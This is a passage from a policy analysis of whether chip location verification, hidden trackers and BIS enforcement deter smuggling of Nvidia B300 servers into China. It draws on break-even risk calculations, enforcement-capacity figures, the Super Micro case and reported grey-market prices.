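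The break-even chance of seizure is lower if the shell company gets only part of the final price. If it sells a $550,000 server to a broker for $700,000, and the broker collects the rest of the $3 million, a 22% chance of seizure makes the shell company's part of the trade unprofitable. Inspecting shipments could therefore deter shell companies far more than locating chips already running in China.

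An executive at a server maker has far more to lose, including a salary, a career and possibly years of freedom. Nagin notes that people can lose their social and economic standing just from being arrested. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the three men accused in the Super Micro case included an executive and another senior employee. If the allegations are true, the prospect of these losses did not deter them. They may have thought the risk was tiny, and tracking could change that.

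Suppliers can be fined for illegal exports. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, cites a US company that pleaded guilty and paid $140 million after its chip software powered simulations of hypersonic missiles for China's military. Tracking would make it harder for suppliers to plead ignorance. BIS guidance forbids exporters to "self-blind", meaning to avoid information that might reveal a diversion. A manufacturer would have a much weaker defence if it kept selling to a customer after seeing that customer's chips fail their location checks. Some would-be smugglers would then give up because nobody would sell to them.

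A data centre that needs new chips every year risks losing its supply if it is suspected of diverting them. This threat depends mostly on detection, because a supplier can act on suspicion alone. Suppose the operator expects to earn $30 million over the next few years from chips it can buy only through authorised channels. Diverting ten servers at April 2026 prices would bring in $4.5 million, so a 15% chance of losing that future supply would cancel out the gain. A front company that never meant to run a real business has no such earnings to lose, though its data centre may look much the same from outside.

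Buyers in China face little risk at home, since selling the chips is legal there. *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), by the technology outlet GamersNexus, calls the trade "just a market". Buyers' main risk is US sanctions, such as being put on BIS's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. Being listed could badly hurt a company that has overseas customers or needs American software, but a company already on the list has much less to lose.

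Being large and prominent does not seem to be enough by itself to deter a company from buying restricted chips. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported such chips at one of China's largest telecoms companies.

### Large clusters and small lots

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, argues in *The Chip Security Act* (2025) that location checks would deter large data centre projects most, because the operator of a large cluster would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. If each fake has a 99.9% chance of working and each chip's result is independent, the chance that every fake works is 99% for one eight-chip server but under 1% for a cluster of 5,000 chips.

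Large clusters are also harder to keep secret. They need buildings, power, network connections and staff, and they may take dozens of shipments to fill. If 50 people know about a diversion and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 39%. With five people, it is about 5%.

Another bill that FAI supports, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would encourage such reports by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips bring in. A $5 million fine would yield a reward of $500,000 to $1.5 million. But the reward comes only from money the government collects, so a tip about a shell company with no assets might earn nothing.

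FAI's argument is weaker if one trick works on every chip. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use private high-speed fibre connections to make distant chips appear closer, or take control of a landmark server and falsify its timings. Either would be expensive to set up, but extending it to another thousand chips might then cost very little. If the setup cost $2 million (an invented figure), a smuggler at late-2025 prices would need to sell 24 servers to cover it, which a large operator could afford but a small reseller could not. At November prices, selling one server would more than cover it.

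Large schemes can also offset a fixed penalty more easily. The table assumes a $5 million penalty for every server, but prison sentences don't grow in proportion to the number of servers smuggled. If the penalty is $5 million for the whole scheme and the smuggler keeps the proceeds, 59 servers at late-2025 prices earn enough to offset it. At November prices, three are enough. Beyond that point, smuggling is profitable even if the authorities are certain to catch the smuggler after delivery.

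Confiscating the sale price closes most of this gap, because the smuggler then stands to lose more as the scheme grows. Smuggling becomes unprofitable once the risk exceeds (P − C) ÷ P, however many servers the smuggler sells. The same limit applies to a shell company facing seizure. It is only 15% at late-2025 prices, but 82% at November prices.

Large clusters are more likely to be found, but their owners can afford better ways of hiding them and can survive penalties that would ruin a small reseller. Tracking would deter these owners most if every chip had to pass its own check and fines rose with the number of chips diverted.

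### Can an imperfect check deter smuggling?

Supporters of location verification agree that it needn't be perfect. IAPS expects it to help by both "deterring and catching smuggling attempts". FAI calls timed pings a "powerful, low-cost deterrent" even though software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) similarly argues that early signals would let BIS act faster, raising the risk for would-be smugglers. None of them estimates how many smugglers would give up.

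In principle they are right, since even at November prices smugglers don't need to face certain capture before the trade stops paying. But a failed location check is only the start of the process that leads to a penalty. Suppose the check flags 80% of diverted chips, investigators pursue 20% of those cases, and half of the investigations end in a penalty. The chance of paying the penalty is

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8%

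With a $5 million penalty per server and detection after delivery, that rate would have been far above the 1.7% needed in late 2025, just short of the 9% needed in April 2026, and far short of the 49% needed in November.

A perfect check would raise the 8% only to 10%, while doubling the share of cases that investigators pursue would raise it to 16%. Once a check works reasonably well, BIS would therefore deter more smuggling by hiring investigators than by making the signal harder to fake. Avellar and Grunewald also stress that verification detects violations but enforcing the rules requires follow-up. The calculation holds only if smugglers know these odds, because they respond to the risk they believe they face.

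Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive. That argument also depends on the price, because a small extra cost deters smugglers who work on thin margins but hardly matters to those making large profits. Suppose faking a location costs $50,000 per server. In late 2025 that would have taken more than half of the $85,000 profit and cut the after-delivery limit from 1.7% to 0.7%. In November, when the profit was more than $2 million per server, it would have cut the limit only from 49% to 48%.

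When margins are that wide, lowering the price buyers will pay could deter smugglers more than raising their risk of being caught. Nagin and colleagues give the example of car radios that stop working once stolen, which leave thieves with less to gain. An AI chip that shut down outside its permitted location would have a similar effect, though the Chip Security Act does not require this. If the fear of buying a useless server halved the November price to $1.5 million, the risk at which smugglers break even would fall from 31% to 15% if servers are seized before payment, and from 49% to 19% if smugglers are caught after delivery.

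## Is the threat of being caught credible, and have smugglers reacted to it?

Tracking deters smugglers only while they expect it to lead to punishment, and they will soon stop expecting punishment if it never comes. Suppose smugglers believe that the authorities catch one shipment in ten. If that were true, 30 shipments in a row would get through only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). A broker who has seen 30 in a row get through will probably conclude that the real risk is much lower.

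Deterrence therefore depends on detection, because the authorities must find some diversions, other smugglers must hear about them, and someone must face consequences. The smugglers whose conduct has become public mostly responded to the risk of being caught by hiding their trade better.

### How many cases BIS can handle

BIS has about 200 enforcement agents, according to an insider cited in *Top Trump Goon's Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed* (Kimmins, 2026). They police everything the agency controls, from aircraft parts to AI chips. In February 2026, the head of BIS enforcement, David Peters, told a House subcommittee that resources were "spread thin" and that violators were exploiting the agency's small staff by diverting more goods (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters, 2026).

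Investigations by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, and the agency completed 53 administrative cases, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That is about 0.6 convictions or completed cases per agent. If location checks produced 100 well-founded new cases a year, BIS would need about 170 agents, most of its present force, to finish them at the same rate. The estimate is rough because one investigation can produce several convictions and some of the 65 were for smuggling drugs or firearms. Still, BIS could easily end up with more leads than it can pursue.

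Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has requested $450 million for 2027, according to Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million. The administration wants to hire 290 more agents, which would more than double the force, and add 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. But Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* put BIS staff turnover at nearly 20%, and new agents will take time to become useful.

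Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts their cost, with support staff, at nearly $152 million. This is plausible, since BIS enforcement had a budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. However, $95 million of that came from one company, Cadence, which had sold chip-design tools to blacklisted Chinese buyers. An agency that justifies its budget by its fines has a reason to pursue suppliers that can pay large fines before shell companies with no money.

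Extra agents also won't help if nobody follows up on what they find. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. In these checks, an officer visits the recipient to confirm that the goods are there and properly used. BIS had left 99 of the checks open, some for years, and had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases staff did not add a recipient with an unsatisfactory result to the watch list, and in five they did not open a preliminary investigation. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The agency has since acted on the 13 cases and accepted the auditors' recommendations.

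There were about 9.3 million exports, so those 642 checks amount to roughly seven per 100,000. This rate understates enforcement, because the total includes ordinary goods that don't need inspection. It also has little bearing on smuggled AI chips, whose paperwork usually lists a country such as Malaysia as the destination. The poor follow-up is more relevant, because failed chip location checks would need follow-up too.

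*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a related objection to chip tracking. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and some data centres have no outside connection, so a missing signal doesn't prove diversion. The paper recommends more investigators, more BIS staff posted abroad and data-sharing with customs agencies in places such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Those are good reasons to hire investigators as well as track chips, but weaker reasons to do without tracking, since a larger force would still need to know where to look. Private auditors could do some of the checking, but only the government can bring charges.

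### Investigations that stalled

Smugglers must also believe that officials want to pursue them. In November 2026 The Atlantic reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reassigned BIS agents to serve as bodyguards on his private aircraft and at his homes. The Commerce Department confirmed that it had temporarily given some agents protective duties, citing security threats (Thomas, 2026, *Lutnick Pulled Agents From US AI Chip Security*). An insider said three or four agents were reassigned at a time, which is about 2% of the force, so the direct loss of capacity was small.

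The accusation that officials blocked cases is more serious. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, a December investigation, reports insiders' accounts of interference from the top of the Commerce Department. Dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Frustrated investigators began passing cases to the FBI.

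BIS's leaders give a very different account. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Jeffrey Kessler (2026) testified in July as head of the agency that it was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever". BIS counted 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, and about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties, up from about $16 million. Both accounts could be true, because the totals cover every kind of controlled export, so they could have risen while Nvidia cases stalled.

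BIS presents these figures as evidence that it is "restoring the power of deterrence". They show that it punished more people, which is one condition for deterrence, but they don't measure how many smugglers gave up. Smugglers may think the risk has risen when they read about an indictment and fallen when they read about abandoned investigations. They still can't count on getting away with it, because the FBI is involved.

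### Whom the penalties can hurt

The largest civil fine BIS can impose is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For a server sold at $550,000, the maximum is $1.1 million. At November 2026 prices, a smuggler could pay that fine on every server and still make a profit of about $1.35 million on each. If BIS could base the fine on the $3 million paid in China, the maximum would be $6 million, and smuggling would lose money on average once the risk of a fine exceeded about 41%.

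Peters told Congress that these fines are too low to deter and contrasted them with the maximum of about $1.2 million per transaction for illegal arms exports. But the two limits are almost the same for a single AI server. A better argument for higher fines is that the profit on a smuggled server has grown to more than twice the fine on a sale at the US price.

An honest supplier, by contrast, doesn't share in the Chinese price, so a fine of twice the sale value would cost it many times its profit on the sale. BIS has shown it will impose such fines on large companies. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty, the legal maximum, against Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted company. Executives also face prison if prosecutors can bring them to court. Each defendant in the Super Micro case faces a maximum of 20 years.

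Many smugglers live in countries where American prosecutors would need the local government's help to reach them. Sometimes that government helps, or acts under its own law. Singapore's authorities raided more than 20 locations in early 2025 and charged three people with falsifying paperwork for chips officially bound for Malaysia, according to a letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2026). The United States can also stop shipments when it cannot arrest their owners. BIS reported 705 shipment detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025, across all controlled goods.

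Even if no court can punish a company, Nvidia can hurt it by refusing to supply new chips, repairs, spare parts or software support. This threat matters most to a cloud company in Malaysia or Singapore with a legitimate fleet to maintain, and least to a buyer in China who never expected official support for smuggled servers. Detection is especially useful here because Nvidia can cut off a dishonest customer only if it knows which customer lost the chips.

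### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities have also used hidden trackers to follow AI chips before they reach a data centre. In August 2025, Reuters' *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reported that they did this for selected shipments at high risk of diversion to China. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside some of the servers. Investigators have used the same method for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

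The trackers are mainly for detection, and sources told Reuters that they help build cases against those who profit from smuggling. But five people in the server supply chain knew about the trackers before Reuters published its story, and anyone in the trade could learn about them afterward. Wide awareness of trackers can deter smugglers even if very few shipments contain one. Researchers have studied this possibility with cars.

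The deterrent is limited in this case because the authorities put trackers only in shipments already under investigation. A smuggler who is confident that nobody suspects them has little to fear. Putting trackers in random shipments would give that smuggler a reason to worry. If 2% of all shipments carried a working tracker, a smuggler sending 50 shipments would have about a 64% chance of sending at least one with a tracker (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But investigators would have to follow many legitimate shipments, which BIS cannot do.

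Smugglers' obvious response is to search for the trackers. A search makes smuggling slower and slightly more expensive, but even several days of labour costs little compared with a profit of more than $2 million per server. Small trackers inside the servers are harder to deal with, because a smuggler who finds one on the box cannot be sure there are no others. A smuggler who finds any tracker also learns that investigators are already interested, and a cautious one might then abandon that load and perhaps the intermediary who supplied it. That would be deterrence, but if the smuggler removed the tracker and carried on, the authorities would lose both the shipment and their evidence.

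Reuters' account shows that trackers exist and that people in the trade knew about them, but not that anyone stopped smuggling as a result. The authorities could not easily find out either, because when a tracked shipment arrives where it should, they cannot tell whether the company was honest all along or was deterred.

### The Super Micro case

The March 2026 indictment provides the clearest evidence of how smugglers respond to the risk of being caught. Prosecutors accuse three men of conspiring to export $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and was an executive vice president and board member. None of the allegations described here is a conviction.

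Prosecutors allege that the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas carrying the real servers' labels. If so, the conspirators took the threat of inspection seriously enough to prepare for it, but they kept smuggling. The replicas probably added little to the cost of a $550,000 server.

Better inspections could make this kind of concealment far more expensive. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment runs, look for signs of label tampering, and check the identity of company representatives against names submitted in advance. A non-working replica would fail the first test. If inspectors also used the chip's secret key to verify its identity, a replica could pass only if it contained the original chip, so that chip could not be smuggled. Such inspections might lead some smugglers to give up, whereas checking only serial-number stickers leads them to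 copy the stickers.

Other cases show similar behaviour. The letter from Cotton's office describes a ring that bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who hide the real customer, and removed the manufacturer's labels before trying to ship the chips to China. In another case, four men built a network to send chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Police arrested the ringleader days before he was due to become chief technology officer of a cloud company, so a career in the legitimate industry had not deterred him.

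These cases cannot show how common such boldness is, because a distributor who considered the same scheme and declined would leave no court record. The Super Micro arrests may have deterred some distributors. Grey-market prices rose afterwards, which may be because suppliers held back, but rising demand could also have raised them.

The case probably deters executives more than shell companies. Before March 2026, a senior manager could have assumed that the authorities would blame an obscure reseller in Malaysia for any diversion. That assumption is much harder to sustain now that prosecutors have indicted a co-founder. But smugglers also learned from the case what inspectors overlooked, so BIS will get the full benefit only if its inspections improve before others copy the scheme.

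### Do buyers in China fear sanctions?

Buyers in China mainly risk being put on the Entity List, and that threat depends on BIS using the list. BIS added 142 entities in 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said in a July 2026 letter that BIS had added none since 9 October 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also cited reports that BIS had refused to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks.

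DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, was one of the companies that escaped listing. In February 2026 a US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned Blackwell chips. In June the US government was still holding off on blacklisting the company. Other Chinese developers could reasonably conclude that even a public accusation from a US official doesn't necessarily lead to sanctions.

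The risk looked more real by late November, when the International Business Times reported that the US government had blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary over AI chip risks. Alibaba promised to fight the decision in court, which suggests that large companies care about being blacklisted, but it doesn't show whether they care enough to refuse smuggled chips.

A company that fears sanctions could still use the chips remotely by letting a less exposed firm own the servers. The company would be reacting to the threat, and the intermediary would want a fee, but the chips would still be in China doing the same work. American officials would also have more trouble identifying the real user. For a policy meant to limit China's computing power, that outcome is a much smaller gain than persuading the company to give up the purchase.

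People who hold banned chips do not always hide them carefully. The B300 chips on China Telecom's network came to light in October 2026 because the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of them, enough to fill four servers, through monitoring systems linked to the network, according to Liu in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. China Telecom may not have owned the chips, since a telecoms network also carries its customers' equipment. But whoever owned them had connected banned hardware to a state-owned company's network in a way that let a foreign firm identify it.

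### Still on open sale

Sellers in Shenzhen make even less effort to hide. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 The Washington Post found servers with eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips for sale in the city at $3 million or more. One vendor in the Huaqiangbei electronics market, who gave the name Cheng, told the newspaper at the stall that Russians and Iranians had been customers for four or five years.

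This openness is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems. Cheng breaks no Chinese law by selling the servers and has little reason to hide from American investigators. The people who bought the servers abroad and moved them across the border took the risk, and they may have become fewer or more careful without any visible change at the stall. An offer also doesn't prove that the vendor has a server in stock, or show how many are available.

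But these offers can be genuine only if someone keeps supplying the market, and sellers were still making them eight months after the Super Micro indictment and more than a year after Reuters exposed the trackers. Enforcement may have driven out some smugglers, but enough remained or replaced them for a foreign reporter to find a seller in a public market.

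## What have smuggled AI servers sold for in China?

The smuggling examples above used prices in China for the B300 server, a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Those prices rose from about $585,000 to about $3 million within a year. There is good evidence of a very large rise, but the premium over the US price at any one date is much less certain. Most of the figures are asking prices that a few traders gave to journalists, who compared them with different US prices.

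### Earlier prices, 2024 and 2025

Restricted chips have sometimes been cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. In 2024 the Financial Times found Chinese data centres renting out servers with eight A100 chips for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. These rents are weak evidence of what smugglers charged, because the A100 had been on the market for about two years before the controls of October 2022 and data centres may have bought many of those servers legally.

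By mid-2025 the trade had moved on to the B200, the B300's predecessor. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* calls it the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the Chinese black market. Several distributors started selling B200s in May 2025, shortly after the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. The newspaper estimated that sales of B200s and other banned chips totaled at least $1 billion over three months.

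Its reporters worked from dozens of sales contracts, company filings, and interviews with people who had direct knowledge of the deals. Contracts record what buyers agreed to pay, so they are better evidence than the spoken quotes behind most of the 2026 prices. But the $1 billion is an estimate. According to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025), the contracts showed shipments "estimated to be more than" that sum.

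Advertisements are weaker evidence than either. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in usd1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025) noted that some Chinese companies were already promoting B300s in July 2025. But Nvidia and its partners did not begin shipping the chip until September.

### The B300 price record

The best-documented price dates from April 2026. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan in China, up from about 4 million in late 2025. They relied on four anonymous industry sources, two of whom also said the US price had risen from about $500,000 to $550,000.

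In June the Financial Times put the price of the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand version of the server, at more than 8 million yuan, based on interviews with several chip traders. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* quotes the newspaper as saying the price was 4 million yuan six months earlier. The earlier figure matches Reuters' starting point, though the two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same traders.

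Only one vendor, speaking to The Washington Post, stands behind the next price, $2 million in September.

A price of $2.8 million then appeared in the trade press in early November, for instance in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). It came from a Financial Times report of 3 November, which was mainly about a cap Nvidia had put on its cloud customers' Chinese business. A summary of that report by the Chinese-language service of Sputnik, Russia's state news agency, gives $2.8 million as the October price and about $600,000 as the price of the same equipment on the international market (*媒體：英偉達要求數據中心客戶減少對華業務*, 俄羅斯衛星通訊社, 2026).

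The Washington Post found servers on offer for $3 million to $3.4 million in late November. The most recent figure comes from the South China Morning Post, which reported quotes of $3 million. 方 (2026) relayed that report to Taiwanese readers on 3 December in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

The premium in the table is the extra amount a buyer in China pays, as a share of the comparison price:

premium = (price in China − comparison price) ÷ comparison price

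| Date | Price in China | Comparison price | Premium | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($585,000) | $500,000 | 17% | Reuters |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 82% | Reuters |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 175% | Financial Times |
| September 2026 | $2 million | – | – | Washington Post |
| October 2026 | $2.8 million | $600,000 (international) | 367% | Financial Times |
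| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 400% to 580% | Washington Post |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | – | – | South China Morning Post |

Ferreira describes the late-November prices as a "5x to 6x markup". These are multiples of the US price, so the premiums are 400% to 500%. The top of the range in the table is higher because it is calculated from the highest Chinese quote and the lowest US price.

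### How much the US price matters

The premium in the table more than doubles between April and June, from 82% to 175%, mostly because the US price used for comparison is lower. Reuters' sources said a B300 server cost $550,000 in the United States, and two months later the Financial Times used $400,000. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* repeats the Financial Times' figure, so it isn't independent confirmation.

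The next table applies each comparison price to the whole series, using the lower of the two late-November quotes.

| Date | Premium at $400,000 | Premium at $550,000 | Premium at $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 46% | 6% | −2% |
| April 2026 | 150% | 82% | 67% |
| June 2026 | 175% | 100% | 83% |
| September 2026 | 400% | 264% | 233% |
| October 2026 | 600% | 409% | 367% |
| Late November 2026 | 650% | 445% | 400% |

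If the comparison price is held at $550,000, the premium rises only from 82% in April to 100% in June. For late 2025, whether there was a premium at all depends on which comparison price is used. By November the choice no longer matters much, because the Chinese price is five times even the highest comparison price.

Of the three, $550,000 is the most sensible single choice because it is a US price for the generic eight-chip server and falls in the middle of the range The Washington Post used seven months later. It is a little too high for late 2025, when Reuters' sources put the US price at $500,000.

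The reported prices may differ partly because servers with the same eight chips can have different memory, storage and networking equipment, and the reports rarely give those details. The Financial Times apparently described the product behind the October price as "rack-scale", but Nvidia's rack-scale Blackwell systems contain 72 chips and cost millions of dollars everywhere. The October product sells for $600,000 outside China, so it is almost certainly an ordinary eight-chip server, and its price probably belongs in the series.

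The price in Malaysia or Singapore matters more to a smuggler than the US price, and it may have fallen recently. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the new US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, sellers proposed deals for thousands of B300s meant for data centres that serve Chinese companies. If those sellers accepted less than $600,000 per server, the gap between what smugglers pay and what they charge was wider in late November than the table suggests.

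### How reliable are the quotes?

Asking prices may be higher than sale prices, because buyers can bargain and a trader talking to a journalist has no reason to name the lowest price they would accept. Completed sales are hard to find because, as Pan and colleagues report, many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions. The Washington Post could not authenticate the servers on offer in November, so some of the highest quotes may have been for fake or nonexistent servers.

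The two latest reports also conflict on whether the servers are available. Resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had sold out and that buyers who wanted something immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. Both reports could be right if vendors take orders first and look for a server afterwards. In that case, the $3 million is a guess at what a server would cost if the vendor could find one.

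Each report also relies on different traders, so a change from one month to the next may only reflect which traders gave prices. The late-November quotes differ by 13%, almost as much as the price in yuan rose between April and June (about 14%). The rise from $1.1 million in June to $2.8 million in October is far too large for differences between traders to explain.

Exchange rates add a smaller error. At the rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar that Reuters used in April, 8 million yuan is about $1.17 million, 6% more than the $1.1 million in the June reports.

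Tax could matter more, at least for the early figures. China charges 13% value-added tax on most goods, while US list prices normally exclude sales tax. If the 4 million yuan quoted in late 2025 included the tax, the pre-tax price was about $518,000, and the premium over Reuters' US price was about 4% rather than 17%. But smuggled servers come without Nvidia's support, so comparing prices alone understates the premium.

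Journalists are also more likely to ask traders about prices when the market is in the news. The 2026 figures all come from reports about shortages, crackdowns or open sales of banned chips. None is from July or August, so they would not show any dip in prices over the summer.

### A check against rents

Rents give a rough idea of whether anyone would pay $3 million for a server. In April, Pan and colleagues found rents as high as 190,000 yuan (about $28,000) a month on a one-year contract, presumably for a whole server. At that rate, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan for a server would earn it back in about three years, before electricity and staff costs, which is slow but not absurd for hardware that becomes outdated quickly.

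At $3 million and the same rent, the owner would need nine years to recover the purchase price. Recovering it in three would require charging about $83,000 a month, three times the April rent. Rents in China have risen since the remote-access rule, by almost 10% from mid-November, according to 方. They may also have risen over the summer, but they would have had to triple from the April level for the purchase to make sense as a rental investment.

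The Chinese rent in April was lower than the US rent in the autumn. The US rate for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. If the November rate is for one chip, renting eight cost about $42,000 a month. The comparison is rough, because the dates differ and one-year contracts normally come with a discount. But it gives some reason to think that few buyers pay $3 million, and that the ones who pay that much want the server for their own work and cannot get the computing power another way.

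### What the errors do to the smuggler's calculation

The uncertainty affects the start of the series far more than the end. In the earlier example, a smuggler faces a $5 million penalty per server and can be caught only after delivery. At the late-2025 price of $585,000, smuggling a server that cost $400,000 to buy was profitable on average as long as the risk of being caught stayed below 3.7%. If the server cost $600,000, smuggling it lost money even with no risk of being caught.

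If buyers in November bargained the $3 million asking price down by a fifth, to $2.4 million, the smuggler's break-even risk would fall from 49% to 37%, assuming a purchase cost of $550,000. At half the asking price, the break-even risk would be 19%, still about five times the highest estimate for late 2025.

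## What does the price premium say about deterrence?

When smugglers give up, fewer servers reach China and the rest sell for more. Successful deterrence should therefore raise the premium, but so should growing demand. Both contributed in 2026, when the premium on a B300 server rose from roughly 17% to more than 400%. No tracking mandate was in force, so none of that rise was due to one. The prices can still give a rough idea of how much smugglers demanded for taking risks before any tracking mandate, and how much of the premium had other causes.

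### What a premium is made of

Part of the premium covers handling costs such as freight, paperwork, brokers and import tax. Another part compensates smugglers for the risk of losing servers and facing penalties. If buyers want more servers than smugglers can deliver, they also bid up the price, and this scarcity margin goes to whoever has the stock.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, derived a formula for the price of an illegal product when sellers compete freely:

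price = c + A + θ(c + A) + θF

Here c is what the product would cost legally, A is the cost of evading the authorities and F is the penalty. The odds of being caught, θ, are p ÷ (1 − p), so a 20% chance gives θ = 0.25, or one load lost for every four delivered. The term θ(c + A) covers lost goods and θF covers punishment. The formula is the break-even price given earlier for seizure before payment, with the cost of evasion added. It includes no scarcity margin because new sellers would enter and compete that margin away. Where new smugglers can't enter quickly, the price can stay well above this level.

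The Chinese business magazine Caijing investigated Shenzhen's server trade in October, and its report, 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), allows a rough breakdown of one month's price. In September a B300 server for immediate delivery cost more than 15 million yuan in Shenzhen. A contract of 8 September for delivery in four to eight weeks gave a price of 10.3 million yuan, including tax. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the September price breaks down like this:

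| Part of the September price | Million yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US price ($550,000) | 3.7 | 25% |
| Import tax at 13% | 1.2 | 8% |
| Rest of the price for later delivery | 5.4 | 36% |
| Extra for immediate delivery | 4.7 | 31% |

A seller who agrees to 10.3 million yuan presumably expects the price to cover their costs and risk. If so, most of the extra 4.7 million is a margin due to scarcity. Some of it reflects the buyer's risk of paying for a server that never arrives, because buyers accept less certain delivery only at a discount.

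Under the September contract, a seller who sold a promised server to someone else owed the original buyer a refund and a penalty of 30% of the price. Breaking the contract was therefore profitable once the market price was more than 30% above the agreed price, and in September it was at least 45% above. One broker told 财经杂志 that all the servers available for immediate delivery came from contracts broken in this way.

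Handling seems to be cheap, apart from tax. A courier who brought one B300 server from Japan in March and another in April had thought 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) was a fair cut for each. A broker hoped for $5,000 per server, about 0.2% of the September price. Most of the 5.4 million yuan in the table must therefore be payment for risk and additional scarcity margin, but the contract doesn't show how much is due to each.

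### Enforcement as a tax on smugglers

The idea that illegal sellers charge their customers for risk comes from research on drugs. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set it out in their 1986 essay *Risks and Prices*. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) says enforcement acts "almost like a tax". If police seize a third of all drugs year after year, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they need to deliver, and users pay for the lost half kilogram. Dealers also expect extra pay for the risk of prison, much as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people with similar but safer jobs.

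This tax is very large for cocaine. Caulkins and Reuter estimated that in 1990 the wholesale price in Colombia made up about 1% of the cost of supplying American users. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24%, compensation for physical danger 33%, and seized drugs and assets another 8% to 11%.

In late 2025 the US price of a smuggled server made up about 85% of its price in China. Much of what makes cocaine expensive doesn't apply to servers, because selling them is legal inside China and nobody has to divide them into thousands of small street sales. But a seized server is expensive to replace. A smuggler who lost one in late 2025 needed the profit from about six others to make up for it. At November 2026 prices, the profit from one delivery would pay for four lost servers.

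The theory has a poor record of predicting what happens when enforcement gets tougher. Caulkins and Reuter think the risk of prison for an American cocaine seller was probably more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* and concluded that prohibition itself raises prices a great deal, but found little evidence that more arrests or seizures raise them further. They warned that the studies were few and had serious weaknesses. Still, if tougher enforcement rarely has a visible effect on drug prices, a price rise after a crackdown on chips is weak evidence that the crackdown caused it.

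### Did a 17% premium mean weak deterrence?

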